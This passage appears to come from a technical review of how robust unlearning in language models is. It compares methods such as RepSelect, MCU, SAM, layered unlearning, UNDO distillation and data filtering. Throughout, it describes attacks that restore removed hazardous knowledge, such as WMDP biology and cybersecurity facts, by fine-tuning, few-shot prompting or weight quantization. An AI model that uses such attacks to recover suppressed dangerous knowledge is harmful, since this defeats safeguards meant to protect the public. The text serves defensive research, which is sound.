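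Unlearning without CIR raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 10% to 36% and lowered the MMLU score from 65.1% to between 45.5% and 61.8%. With CIR, this loss rose by at most 1% in the experiments on the two WMDP sets, so CIR's advantage did not come from damaging the model more.

The rows also start from different accuracies. Before the attack on WMDP-Cyber, accuracy was 20.2% for MLP breaking with CIR and 25.9% when MCU was added. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared checkpoints with similar accuracies after unlearning, 23.6% and 23.9%. After relearning, accuracy rose to 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it. A similar comparison on WMDP-Bio gave 29.6% without MCU and 25.4% with it. The MCU models had trained for more steps, about twice as many on WMDP-Cyber, so the size of the weight change may also have differed.

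Removing directions helped only when they were the high-variance ones. Xiao and colleagues compared removing the 32 leading directions with removing 32 from the middle of the ranking or 32 random ones. Post-attack accuracy on WMDP-Cyber was 31.6% after removing the leading directions, 36.9% after removing the middle ones and 37.6% after removing random ones. The last two figures are about the same as without MCU. WMDP-Bio showed the same order with smaller differences.

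The results also depend heavily on the number of directions removed and the use of the mean. On WMDP-Bio, removing two directions instead of eight raised post-attack accuracy from 26.4% to 36.7%, and leaving out the mean raised it to 35.4%. Both are worse than the 29.7% without MCU, so a gain of three or four points in the table is weak evidence by itself. But MCU also improved on MLP breaking with CIR in two other models. On WMDP-Cyber, it lowered post-attack accuracy from 30.3% to 24.3% in Gemma2-9B and from 41.7% to 36.4% in Qwen3-8B.

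Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can also improve on CIR, without singling out any directions. It trains a model so that small changes to its weights don't undo the unlearning. Combined with MLP breaking and CIR, SAM held WMDP-Cyber accuracy to 28.5% after relearning, better than MCU's 31.6%. MCU did better on the other two datasets, by 5 and 6 points.

### RepSelect filters one summed gradient

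RepSelect is the successor to CIR. It finds the directions to suppress from the weight gradient itself, which saves recording every activation, and it changes the weights only once:

1. It trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set for one epoch, so that the model displays the unwanted knowledge or behaviour more strongly.
2. With the adapter active, it passes once through the forget set and adds up the gradients for unlearning by gradient ascent. This gives a matrix G for each weight matrix in the MLP blocks.
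3. It discards the adapter and computes the 512 largest singular values of G, with their input and output directions.
4. It shrinks G along these directions on both the input side and the output side.
5. It subtracts αG from the weights, where α sets the strength of the edit.

The shrinking is called soft collapse. On the input side, it is equivalent to replacing each activation a with

a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − λₘᵢₙ/λᵢ)(a·vᵢ)vᵢ,

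where vᵢ is the i-th input direction, λᵢ is its singular value and λₘᵢₙ is the smallest of the 512. The component along vᵢ is therefore multiplied by λₘᵢₙ/λᵢ. If there were only three singular values, 50, 10 and 5, the three components would keep 10%, 50% and 100% of their size. All other directions stay unchanged.

Since RepSelect does the same on the output side, each singular value λᵢ of G becomes λₘᵢₙ²/λᵢ. The values 50, 10 and 5 become 0.5, 2.5 and 5, which reverses their order. The first piece held 95% of the squared length of these three and now holds less than 1%. RepSelect thus moves the edit into lower-variance directions and also raises its effective rank, by spreading an update dominated by a few pieces over many more. Its success alone can't show which of these two changes matters.

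A developer can save the filtered update and try it at several strengths without repeating the training. Sondej and colleagues report that a run takes 5 to 20 minutes. They compare this with about five hours for a baseline, but that figure covers a search over 30 settings, and the same kind of search took 3.6 hours for RepSelect.

### Results for knowledge and for tendencies

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five existing methods, including NPO, RMU and gradient difference. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which activates only part of its weights for each token. Three of the five forget sets contained knowledge: WMDP-Bio, WMDP-Cyber and facts about ten famous people. The other two contained tendencies, namely answers that assist cruelty to animals and answers that flatter the user.

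Every method had to stay within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.01 from the original model on Wikipedia text. The researchers then attacked the model by fine-tuning it for ten epochs on related data, and recorded the highest average probability per token of the held-out answers. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect reduced this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best baseline did, with a median of 10.

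These scores are averages over the best 10 of 30 settings, chosen by the same measure used in the comparison. Sondej and colleagues also compared the median settings, where RepSelect kept most of its advantage and the baselines had almost no effect in most cases.

The absolute values show how much the result depends on what the model has to forget.

| Model and forget set | Original model | After RepSelect | After fine-tuning attack |
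|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WMDP-Bio | 0.160 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Qwen, WMDP-Bio | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Llama, animal abuse | 0.156 | 0.128 | 0.178 |
| Qwen, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.183 |

On biology facts in Llama, the fine-tuning attack recovered little after RepSelect. In a separate run, RepSelect scored 0.038 after the attack, compared with 0.148 for NPO and 0.168 for the original model after the same fine-tuning. RepSelect's reduction from the original model's score was 0.130, 6.5 times NPO's 0.020. When the models wrote their own answers after the attack, the original model produced 28.3% of the words in the correct answer, the best baseline 25.2% and RepSelect 16.9%.

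After the attack, both models were more likely to give the harmful answers on animal abuse than the original models were before any fine-tuning. The same attack also makes the original models more likely to give these answers, so unlearning still helped, but Sondej and colleagues put the reduction at only about 13% per token. They argue that this compounds, leaving 0.1% of the original probability over a 50-token answer. But this is the probability of one exact wording, and a model can express the same harmful content in many others.

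Sondej and Yang anticipated this weakness. Filtering out common directions works for facts because the features that distinguish one fact from another are rare. A tendency such as deceptiveness can appear across many texts, so its directions may be among the common ones the filter suppresses.

### Which parts of RepSelect matter

Without soft collapse, the method failed to unlearn within the disruption limit. The benefit of soft collapse grew as it covered more directions, up to 128, and then changed little up to 1,024, so the exact number within that range is not important.

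In another test, Sondej and colleagues confined the update to one band of directions at a time. Updates to lower-variance bands generally produced more unlearning before the attack and less recovery during it. For animal abuse in Qwen, updates to the high-variance bands initially seemed to produce more unlearning, but the attack reversed more of it, so a developer who measured only before the attack would have chosen the wrong directions.

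The temporary adapter made no difference on the two WMDP sets. On the other three datasets, omitting it reduced the gain by 14% to 66%. Models readily output biology facts when prompted, but they often suppress harmful behaviour, and a gradient can't target behaviour the model isn't displaying. Running several epochs gave no consistent gain over a single update. In early experiments, longer runs lowered the scores further before the attack, but these reductions were less robust to it.

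A version that computes the directions from the retain set instead of the forget set, and divides by the squared singular values, worked better than the one in the main results. With squared values in both cases, using the retain set lowered the post-attack probability on facts about famous people in Qwen from 37.5% to 23.8%. Sondej and colleagues derive this version by finding the update that most raises the loss on forget data for a given change in behaviour on retain data. That update is Σg⁻¹GΣa⁻¹, where Σa and Σg describe how the retain set's activations and output gradients vary. ROME uses an inverse matrix in the same way.

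This derivation, which doesn't involve an attacker, suggests that part of RepSelect's advantage comes from sparing other abilities, which allows a stronger edit within the same limit. In this modified version, filtering both sides beat filtering either side alone in 14 of 15 cases, as expected from the example with shared inputs and outputs.

### Recovery from a few examples in the prompt

Someone without access to the weights can still try to recover unlearned knowledge by putting examples in the prompt. Sondej and colleagues placed five questions with their correct answers before each held-out question. On WMDP-Bio, this raised Llama's score after NPO from 0.139 to 0.511, close to the original model's 0.517, so the knowledge had stayed in the weights. After RepSelect, the score was 0.001, and ten examples didn't raise it.

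The researchers tuned every method again for this attack, so the edited models differed from those in the fine-tuning tests. RepSelect's score for animal abuse in Llama started at 0.000, compared with 0.128 in the fine-tuning tests, and rose to 0.013 after the examples. Part of its resistance to prompting may therefore come from a much stronger edit. Gradient difference also resisted the examples on this dataset, with a score of 0.020.

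### What a tight disruption limit does to the comparison

The limit on Wikipedia loss explains much of the baselines' poor performance. When Sondej and Yang stopped every method once that loss had risen by 0.1%, no baseline lowered accuracy by more than one point. They then raised the baselines' limit to 3%. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, RMU brought WMDP-Cyber accuracy close to guessing but raised the loss by 21%. RepSelect's ratios of 4 to 40 therefore compare how much lasting forgetting the methods achieve with little damage, not how easily an attacker can reverse equal amounts of forgetting.

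Sondej and colleagues varied the limit from 0.003 to 0.3 on WMDP-Bio in Llama. The baselines' post-attack probability stayed above 11% at every limit, compared with 16.8% for the original model. RepSelect's fell from 7.7% at the tightest limit to 0.5% at the loosest. All methods kept the settings chosen for a limit of 0.01, so the baselines might have done somewhat better with new settings for each limit.

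Sondej and Yang make the stronger claim that damage to other abilities is what makes unlearning reversible. In 50 runs, they recorded the accuracy when the loss on retain data had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. Later fine-tuning restored accuracy to at most that level, so it reversed only the forgetting achieved after that point. However, they chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold for which this held.

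RepSelect's results at the loosest limits don't fit this claim well. At a limit of 0.3, the model's MMLU score fell from 71% to 49%, yet this model recovered the least. The damage may have made it harder to retrain in general, so its low recovery is weaker evidence of removal than the results at tighter limits, where MMLU stayed between 69% and 70%.

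## Distance from the original weights as the source of robustness

RepSelect and MCU choose an edit's directions to make it last. An edit might also last because it moves the weights a long way, regardless of direction. This claim is independent of the one about rank. If u and v are unit vectors, the rank-one update s·uvᵀ can have any norm s > 0, and the earlier full-rank diagonal edit can be arbitrarily small.

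In a single linear layer, an attack undoes the same share of an edit no matter how far the edit moves the weights. If distance protects real networks, the protection must come from something that a single linear layer lacks.

### Forgotten images that come back

The best evidence that distance from the original weights makes unlearning robust comes from image classifiers. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) uses them because they are small enough to retrain without the forget set, which gives an exact standard of comparison. In the main experiment, a network with 11 million weights had to forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Classifiers recognise a typical aeroplane whether or not they have trained on that picture, so unlearning can only be tested on unusual ones.

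A model retrained without the 500 forgotten pictures classified just under half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about that level. The researchers then fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on those pictures rose to nearly 100% in several of the unlearned models but hardly changed in the retrained one, so the unlearned models can't have learned to classify them from the retain set alone.

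A common privacy test, which predicts whether a picture was in the training data, did not detect the problem. For SCRUB, one of the methods that failed, the test was right 51.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on new pictures of the same kind also restored the model's knowledge of the forgotten ones, but less than fine-tuning on pictures from its training data did.

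### Distance and barriers

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that predicts which models recover. The first property they tested was the L2 distance ‖θᵤ − θ₀‖, where θ₀ and θᵤ are all the weights of the original and unlearned models. This is the length of ΔW for the whole model. The methods that failed had moved the weights only a little. Two methods that were more robust had moved them further by fine-tuning on the retain set while shrinking the weights.

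The second property was linear mode connectivity. Two models with weights θ₀ and θᵤ are linearly connected if accuracy stays high along the whole straight line between them, (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ for t between 0 and 1. If accuracy drops in between, a barrier of high loss separates them. For example, with a single weight w and the loss (w² − 1)², w = −1 and w = 1 both have a loss of zero, but the midpoint, w = 0, has a loss of 1. Gradient descent with small steps from one side of this barrier doesn't reach the other.

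There was a barrier between the original model and the retrained one, although both had started training from the same random weights. SCRUB produced no barrier between the original model and the unlearned one, but the two more resistant methods did. Overall, distance from the original weights predicted robustness more reliably than the presence of a barrier. One method was designed to create a barrier and did, but it moved the weights relatively little and was less robust than methods that moved them further.

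### Pushing the weights away

That barrier method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and the current model. Siddiqui and colleagues also tested two methods that increase distance directly, both of which fine-tune on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg rewards distance from the original during fine-tuning. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight before fine-tuning. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the model by about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66.

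The table compares Weight Distortion with one of the more resistant older methods, fine-tuning with weight decay. The attack again used only the retain set.

| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget-set accuracy before attack | Forget-set accuracy after attack | Test accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 1 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
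| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

One epoch of Weight Distortion gave more protection than a hundred epochs of the older method, but it lowered test accuracy by about three points. The most robust methods generally had the lowest test accuracy.

Weight Distortion doesn't isolate the effect of distance, though, because noise also overwrites information. Enough noise would erase the original model entirely, and fine-tuning on the retain set would then amount to retraining from scratch. Weight Dist Reg is a cleaner test of distance because it adds no noise. It worked on the main network and on higher-resolution photographs, but it became vulnerable to relearning on a network twice the size. Siddiqui and colleagues had kept the settings from the smaller network and suspect they were the cause.

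They conclude that methods acting only on a model's outputs or activations, without constraining the weights, should struggle to resist relearning. Two members of the team later helped develop a method that seems to be an exception. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) train a language model until a second network can't distinguish its activations on toxic text from those on harmless text. They report strong resistance to relearning, although the training objective doesn't reward distance from the original weights.

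### Edits too small to survive rounding

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, can reverse an edit without any training. The simplest version rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size, max|w|/2ᴺ⁻¹, where max|w| is the largest absolute weight in a group and N is the number of bits. If max|w| is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. Rounding to 4 bits erases the change because both values become 0.3, while rounding to 8 bits preserves it because they become about 0.319 and 0.331.

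In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how quantization affects language models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books. With unlearning methods that also protect the retain set, the models kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. The researchers attribute this recovery to small weight changes. Unlearning benchmarks typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less to avoid disrupting the model, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. Higher learning rates reduced the recovery but damaged the models, and restricting the changes to the most relevant parts of the network helped only with carefully chosen settings.

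Some small weight changes survive rounding. With a step of 0.1, a shift of 0.01 moves roughly one weight in ten across a rounding boundary, and those weights then change by the full 0.1. This may be one reason why results differ. *DurableUn* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding restored forgotten content in Llama 3 8B across seven methods, while 8-bit rounding was harmless. But *Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning*, a two-week solo project on a billion-weight model, found little reversal from quantization. The largest effect came from deleting small weights, which closed up to 42% of the gap to the original model. In Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, rounding restored nothing at any precision that left the model working.

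Whether an edit survives rounding depends on how much it changes individual weights, which total distance doesn't determine. A 4,096 × 4,096 update with 0.001 in every entry has length 4.1, and rounding to steps of 0.1 would erase most of it. An update of the same length spread evenly over only 1,000 entries changes each by 0.13, which is more than one step. The first update has rank one, so low rank doesn't guarantee survival either. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) nevertheless proposes LoRA as a remedy. If it works, it is probably because the adapter makes larger changes to individual weights.

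### The shape of the loss around the edited model

Siddiqui and colleagues measure how far a model has come from its original weights. For an attacker, it matters more how far the model has to move before the knowledge returns. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, build this into training through sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). They represent the attack as a weight change δ of length at most ρ and look for weights θ that minimise

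max ℓ_f(θ + δ) + λℓ_r(θ), with the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model has forgotten, the retain loss ℓ_r is low when its other abilities are intact, and λ balances the two. For small ρ, the worst δ is a step in the direction of the forget loss's gradient, so the first term is approximately ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖. Suppose one candidate model has a forget loss of 1.0 and a gradient norm of 8, and another has a loss of 1.2 and a gradient norm of 1. With ρ = 0.1, they score 1.8 and 1.3, so the method favors the second model, which has forgotten slightly less but whose forget loss is less sensitive to small weight changes.

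In their opening example, Fan and colleagues reversed NPO unlearning on Zephyr-7B with one epoch of training on 20 to 60 forget examples. SAM and several other ways of smoothing the loss consistently made relearning harder for both hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text. They also made the models more resistant to adversarial prompts.

An unlearned model must be some distance from the original weights to be robust, because an attacker could move it back to them. No unlearned model can therefore withstand every weight change as large as its own ΔW. The size of ΔW sets an upper limit on this kind of protection but does not guarantee a minimum, because the knowledge may also return at points much closer to the unlearned model.

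Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure the time the attacker needs. Their relearning convergence delay adds up, over all steps of relearning, how far the error on the forget set still is above its minimum. For gradient descent on a convex loss L, meaning one shaped like a single bowl, they prove that

delay ≤ (λ₁/λ_d) × (L(θᵤ) − L*),

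where L* is the lowest possible loss on the forget set, and λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures of that loss at the unlearned weights. The ratio λ₁/λ_d is the condition number. A high value describes a long, narrow valley, where steps small enough for the steep sides make slow progress along the floor.

Suppose the loss has curvatures of 100 and 1, so its condition number is 100, and an edit raises the loss by 2. If the edit lies along the steep direction, one step of the size Tran and Woo assume repairs it, and the delay is 2. If it lies along the flat direction, each step removes only 1% of the remaining displacement, and the delay is about 100. For a single linear layer with squared error, the curvatures are the variances of the inputs, so the flat directions are the low-variance directions in Xiao and colleagues' recovery law. An edit to such a layer can't change its condition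 number, because the curvature doesn't depend on the weights. In a deep network the curvature does depend on the weights, so an edit can change the condition number.

To raise the condition number, Tran and Woo repeatedly mix the weights with fresh random ones while training on the retain set. Some versions also use gradient ascent on the forget set. On image classifiers, this produced models that were slow to relearn and close to retrained ones in accuracy. But on the image generator Stable Diffusion, adding noise and gradient ascent to two existing unlearning methods shortened the relearning delay, from 538 to 517 with one and from 530 to 507 with the other.

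They attribute the reversal to Adam, the optimiser they used there instead of gradient descent. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, which can speed up progress along flat directions. Language models are usually fine-tuned with Adam or one of its variants, so a defence that slows only plain gradient descent would offer little protection. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the delay, so a high condition number allows slow relearning but doesn't guarantee it.

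### Which weights move

A short repair can undo a long edit. In the earlier layer with inputs 3v + zᵢ, subtracting u(z₁ + … + z₁₀₀₀)ᵀ from W is an edit of length 32 that removes u from the output for every fact. Adding uvᵀ/3, which has length 0.33, restores exactly u to each output. The repaired weights are still 32 away from W, but all 1,000 outputs are correct again.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from language models that distance from the original weights is a misleading measure of robustness. The researchers added random noise to the MLP weights of a model with 14 billion weights until the model was at a distance of 404 from the original. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Fine-tuning on retain data didn't raise it again, but there was little to recover because the noise had removed almost nothing.

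Another proposed predictor is the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG). For the weight Wᵢⱼ, which connects input j to output i, let fⱼ and rⱼ be the typical sizes of input j on forget and retain text. The weight's importance is |Wᵢⱼ|fⱼ/rⱼ for the forget set and |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ/fⱼ for the retain set. FRAG is the cosine similarity between the squared weight changes and the forget importances, minus the same similarity for the retain importances.

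Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The first has an input of size 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and the second has an input of size 1 on forget text and 4 on retain text. The forget importances are 4 and 0.25, and the retain importances are 0.25 and 4. An edit that changes only the first weight has similarities of 0.998 to the forget importances and 0.062 to the retain importances, so its FRAG is 0.94. An edit that changes both weights equally has a FRAG of zero. Making either edit a hundred times larger doesn't change its FRAG.

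The reasoning resembles that for low-variance directions. Training on retain text can barely move a weight whose input is close to zero on that text, so an edit to such weights survives an attack that trains only on retain text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument weakens when the attacker also has forget data, which activates those inputs.

They therefore tested FRAG against fine-tuning on both sets. They unlearned TOFU authors in two Llama 3.2 models with five methods and measured how much more of each forgotten answer the model could complete by itself after the fine-tuning attack. They ranked 30 unlearned models by this increase and compared the ranking with each predictor's. A rank correlation of −1 would mean higher scores always went with less recovery.

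| Models | L2 distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| All, without Chen and colleagues' own method | −0.10 | −0.74 |

FRAG mainly separates methods that delete selected weights, which get high scores, from methods that change all the weights a little, such as NPO and RMU, which score near zero. Chen and colleagues note that it is of little use for comparing robustness within the second group. Linear mode connectivity did worse. It couldn't rank 42 versions of the smaller model unlearned with RMU, NPO, gradient difference or Chen and colleagues' own method, because none of them showed a barrier.

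The paper's own method, forget-retain pruning, sets to zero about 3% of the MLP weights, choosing those that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. It also moves the weights about a hundred times as far as NPO or RMU does, so comparing it with them doesn't fully separate the effect of selection from that of distance. Selective pruning, an older method, is a better comparison because it moves the weights at least as far. At nearly equal usefulness on Llama 3.2 1B, the new method moved the weights by 81 and the older one by 121, and their extraction scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose by 0.10 and 0.11 respectively. On the 3B model the scores rose by 0.10 and 0.26, with slightly lower usefulness for the new method. Better selection therefore gave at least equal protection over a shorter distance, but the gain on the smaller model was slight.

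The comparison with models that never trained on the forgotten authors is stronger evidence against distance as the source of robustness. For the largest forget set on Llama 3.2 1B, this reference model was at a distance of only 3.3 from the original weights. The same attack raised its score by 0.01, compared with 0.14 for selective pruning at a distance of 120. But the reference model was still two to four times as far from the original as the models unlearned with NPO, RMU and gradient methods. Those methods may well have changed the weights too little, even though the pruning result shows that distance alone isn't enough.

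No method withstood a longer attack. After ten epochs on both sets, the score was 0.75 for forget-retain pruning, 0.82 for NPO and 0.999 for RMU. The reference model reached 0.37 by learning the answers from the attack data, so any model would have gained about half of the pruned model's score from that training.

### When forgetting can't be reversed

A large enough change to the weights makes forgetting permanent, but it may destroy the model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify unlearning by whether further training can reverse it and whether it is catastrophic, meaning that abilities the model was meant to keep also collapse. A single round of unlearning was usually reversible and not catastrophic. For a harder test, they applied 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent to Yi-6B, a language model with six billion weights, and then fine-tuned it on the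 forget set.

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after relearning | Retain accuracy after relearning | Activation drift after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | – | 65.5% | 0 |
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 133 |

The distance a model's activations moved during unlearning indicated whether it would recover, while its accuracy after unlearning was a poor predictor. The last column gives this distance, measured between average activations in the plane of the original model's first two principal components and averaged over layers. A small change to the weights near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving the activations in earlier layers almost unchanged, and further training then quickly restores the answers.

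Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how changes in different layers combine. If two successive layers each multiply their input by 1 + e instead of 1, the output changes by 2e + e² times the original input. The interaction term e² makes up 0.5% of the change at e = 0.01, but a third at e = 1. The effects of large edits therefore can't be understood one layer at a time, and the single-layer examples leave out this interaction.

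In the table's irreversible case, the model was broken and couldn't learn the forgotten text even when trained on it. Permanent forgetting without such damage appeared only in a more restricted test. Xu and colleagues used gradient difference with WAGLE, a method that updates only the most influential weights. Forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Retain accuracy also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%.

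The attacker in this test had no forget data, whereas in the main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Since WAGLE also selects which weights to change, its resistance fits Chen and colleagues' account at least as well as an account based on distance.

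## Whether any edit to a finished model can serve as a safeguard

If an explanation based on rank, direction or distance is correct, the right edit to a finished model could last. The fourth view is that no edit will last, because the knowledge is already in the weights.

### Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

Much of the early evidence for this view came from Deeb and Roger's 2024 held-out test. Previous studies often counted the fine-tuning steps a model needed to regain its accuracy, but they had no baseline for comparison. Recovery after 50 steps could mean that the facts were still in the weights or that they are easy to learn. The held-out test removes this ambiguity by measuring accuracy on facts left out of the fine-tuning.

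Deeb and Roger used 628 questions for each attack and tested the model on another 157. Three of their four datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, academic subjects from MMLU, and WMDP questions without near-duplicates. They unlearned each dataset with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers. Among models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material, the recovery rate was at least 88% in every case. The attack still recovered the forgotten years after a stronger RMU edit had cut a model's accuracy on retained material to 25%.

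The result was different on the fourth dataset, which paired invented names with random birth years that the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. After unlearning by gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. No model can score above 100%, so the unlearned models' accuracy must also have been below 35%. That is close to the 31.2% that a model with no knowledge of the birthdays reached after the same attack. An early version of the paper reported successful recovery on this dataset too, but some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the result disappeared when Deeb and Roger corrected the error.

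Some edits to a finished model therefore seem to remove facts, at least facts that a short round of fine-tuning had added. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests on invented facts, such as those about TOFU's fictional writers, may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal, though. To check that their attack could find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the weights. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and the attack raised it to 83%. But they expect the attack to fail if each fact is hidden in a separate place. The edit in example B was of this kind, although anyone who knew the column for each fact could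 have added it back.

### Shared inhibitors and layered unlearning

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that training on some forgotten facts restores others because unlearning adds an inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses answers in certain contexts. If a single inhibitor covers the whole forget set, retraining on any part of the set disables the inhibitor for the whole set. The rank-one edit W − uvᵀ in example A works this way.

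Their method, layered unlearning, is meant to create several inhibitors. It divides the forget set into parts called folds, here A, B and C, and proceeds in stages:

1. Unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while keeping C.
3. Unlearn A, B and C.

An inhibitor that covered everything would fail at stage 1 because the model would lose B and C, so the model has to develop one specific to A. An attacker who later trains on C should disable only the inhibitor from stage 3, leaving A suppressed.

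Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with randomly chosen folds of WMDP. They used RMU and SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO, each with and without layering. The attacker trained the model on either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text about the same material. The table shows accuracy on a fold the attacker had not used.

| Method | Attacker trains on | Test on | Questions: ordinary | Questions: layered | Text: ordinary | Text: layered |
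|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| RMU | A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| SimNPO | C | A | 52% | 42% | 55% | 47% |
| SimNPO | A | C | 50% | 41% | 54% | 40% |

With RMU, layering protected the first fold from an attacker who had the last one, but did not protect the last fold from an attacker who had the first. The score in the top row was 26% when the attacker trained on questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it rose to 36% when the attacker trained on ordinary text instead. Some of the knowledge was therefore probably still there, and training on questions had failed to recover it.

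The one-way barrier also depends on which facts the attacker has. With three random folds of equal size, ten randomly chosen facts include at least one from fold A 98% of the time. One fact may be too few to disable an inhibitor, but an attacker with a broad sample of the forget set would have facts from every fold. Layering is more useful if the developer can predict which facts attackers lack and put those in the first fold.

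More folds would create more inhibitors, but the model has to learn to tell every pair of folds apart. Three folds make three pairs, and ten make 45. Qian and colleagues report that each stage also needs careful tuning. This method can't produce a thousand separate inhibitors, as in example B.

### Two models with the same outputs

The fourth view predicts that an edited model will stay vulnerable even if it behaves exactly like one that never learned the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a second model, called the oracle, on only the English text. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs on both languages almost exactly matched the oracle's.

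The edited model had unlearned Korean perfectly, judging by its outputs. But when Lee and colleagues trained it and the oracle on Korean text for 500 steps, the edited model learned the language much faster. They also trained a network with random initial weights to match the oracle, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The edited model and the randomly initialized network had both been trained to copy the oracle's outputs, so the difference between them came from their initial weights. An experiment in which the models had to forget multiplication and division gave the same result.

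This is better evidence for the fourth view than a high recovery rate after RMU, because a poorly chosen target can't explain the failure. But it applies to edits that train a model on outputs. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether editing selected directions inside the model would leave the same advantage behind.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Developers of real models have no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher and trained a randomly initialised student on its outputs, a process called distillation. The teacher may still hold the forgotten knowledge in its weights, but the student learns only from the outputs, where the knowledge no longer appears. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

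Starting from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ stands for the unlearned weights, N is random noise on the scale normally used to initialise a network, and α and β set the strength. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains noise at 6% of the usual scale. With α = 1 and β = 1, the student starts from scratch. In the Korean experiment, robustness grew roughly in proportion to the compute spent on repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

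With UNDO, the difference between editing a model and replacing it is a matter of degree. Like the noise method of Siddiqui and colleagues, it gains robustness by destroying more of the original model. The quality of the first edit still matters, because the student inherits the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic experiment, an RMU teacher scored 62% on addition and subtraction, the operations it was meant to keep, and 6.8% on the forgotten operations. A teacher trained to spread its probability evenly over all possible answers scored 80% on the kept operations and 1.3% on the forgotten ones, and produced a more robust student.

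Results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and β = 0, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. An attacker could reverse that step by multiplying by 4/3, so the protection has to come from the training that follows. UNDO slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to insufficient training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as pretraining had used. Companies that already distil large models into smaller ones could add an unlearning step beforehand at little extra cost.

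### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove it from the pretraining data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from the WMDP biology papers. Their stricter filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of the set used in a final phase. A looser filter used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the final phase and removed only 5.0% of that set. The classifier used 0.83% of the compute needed to train the model, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

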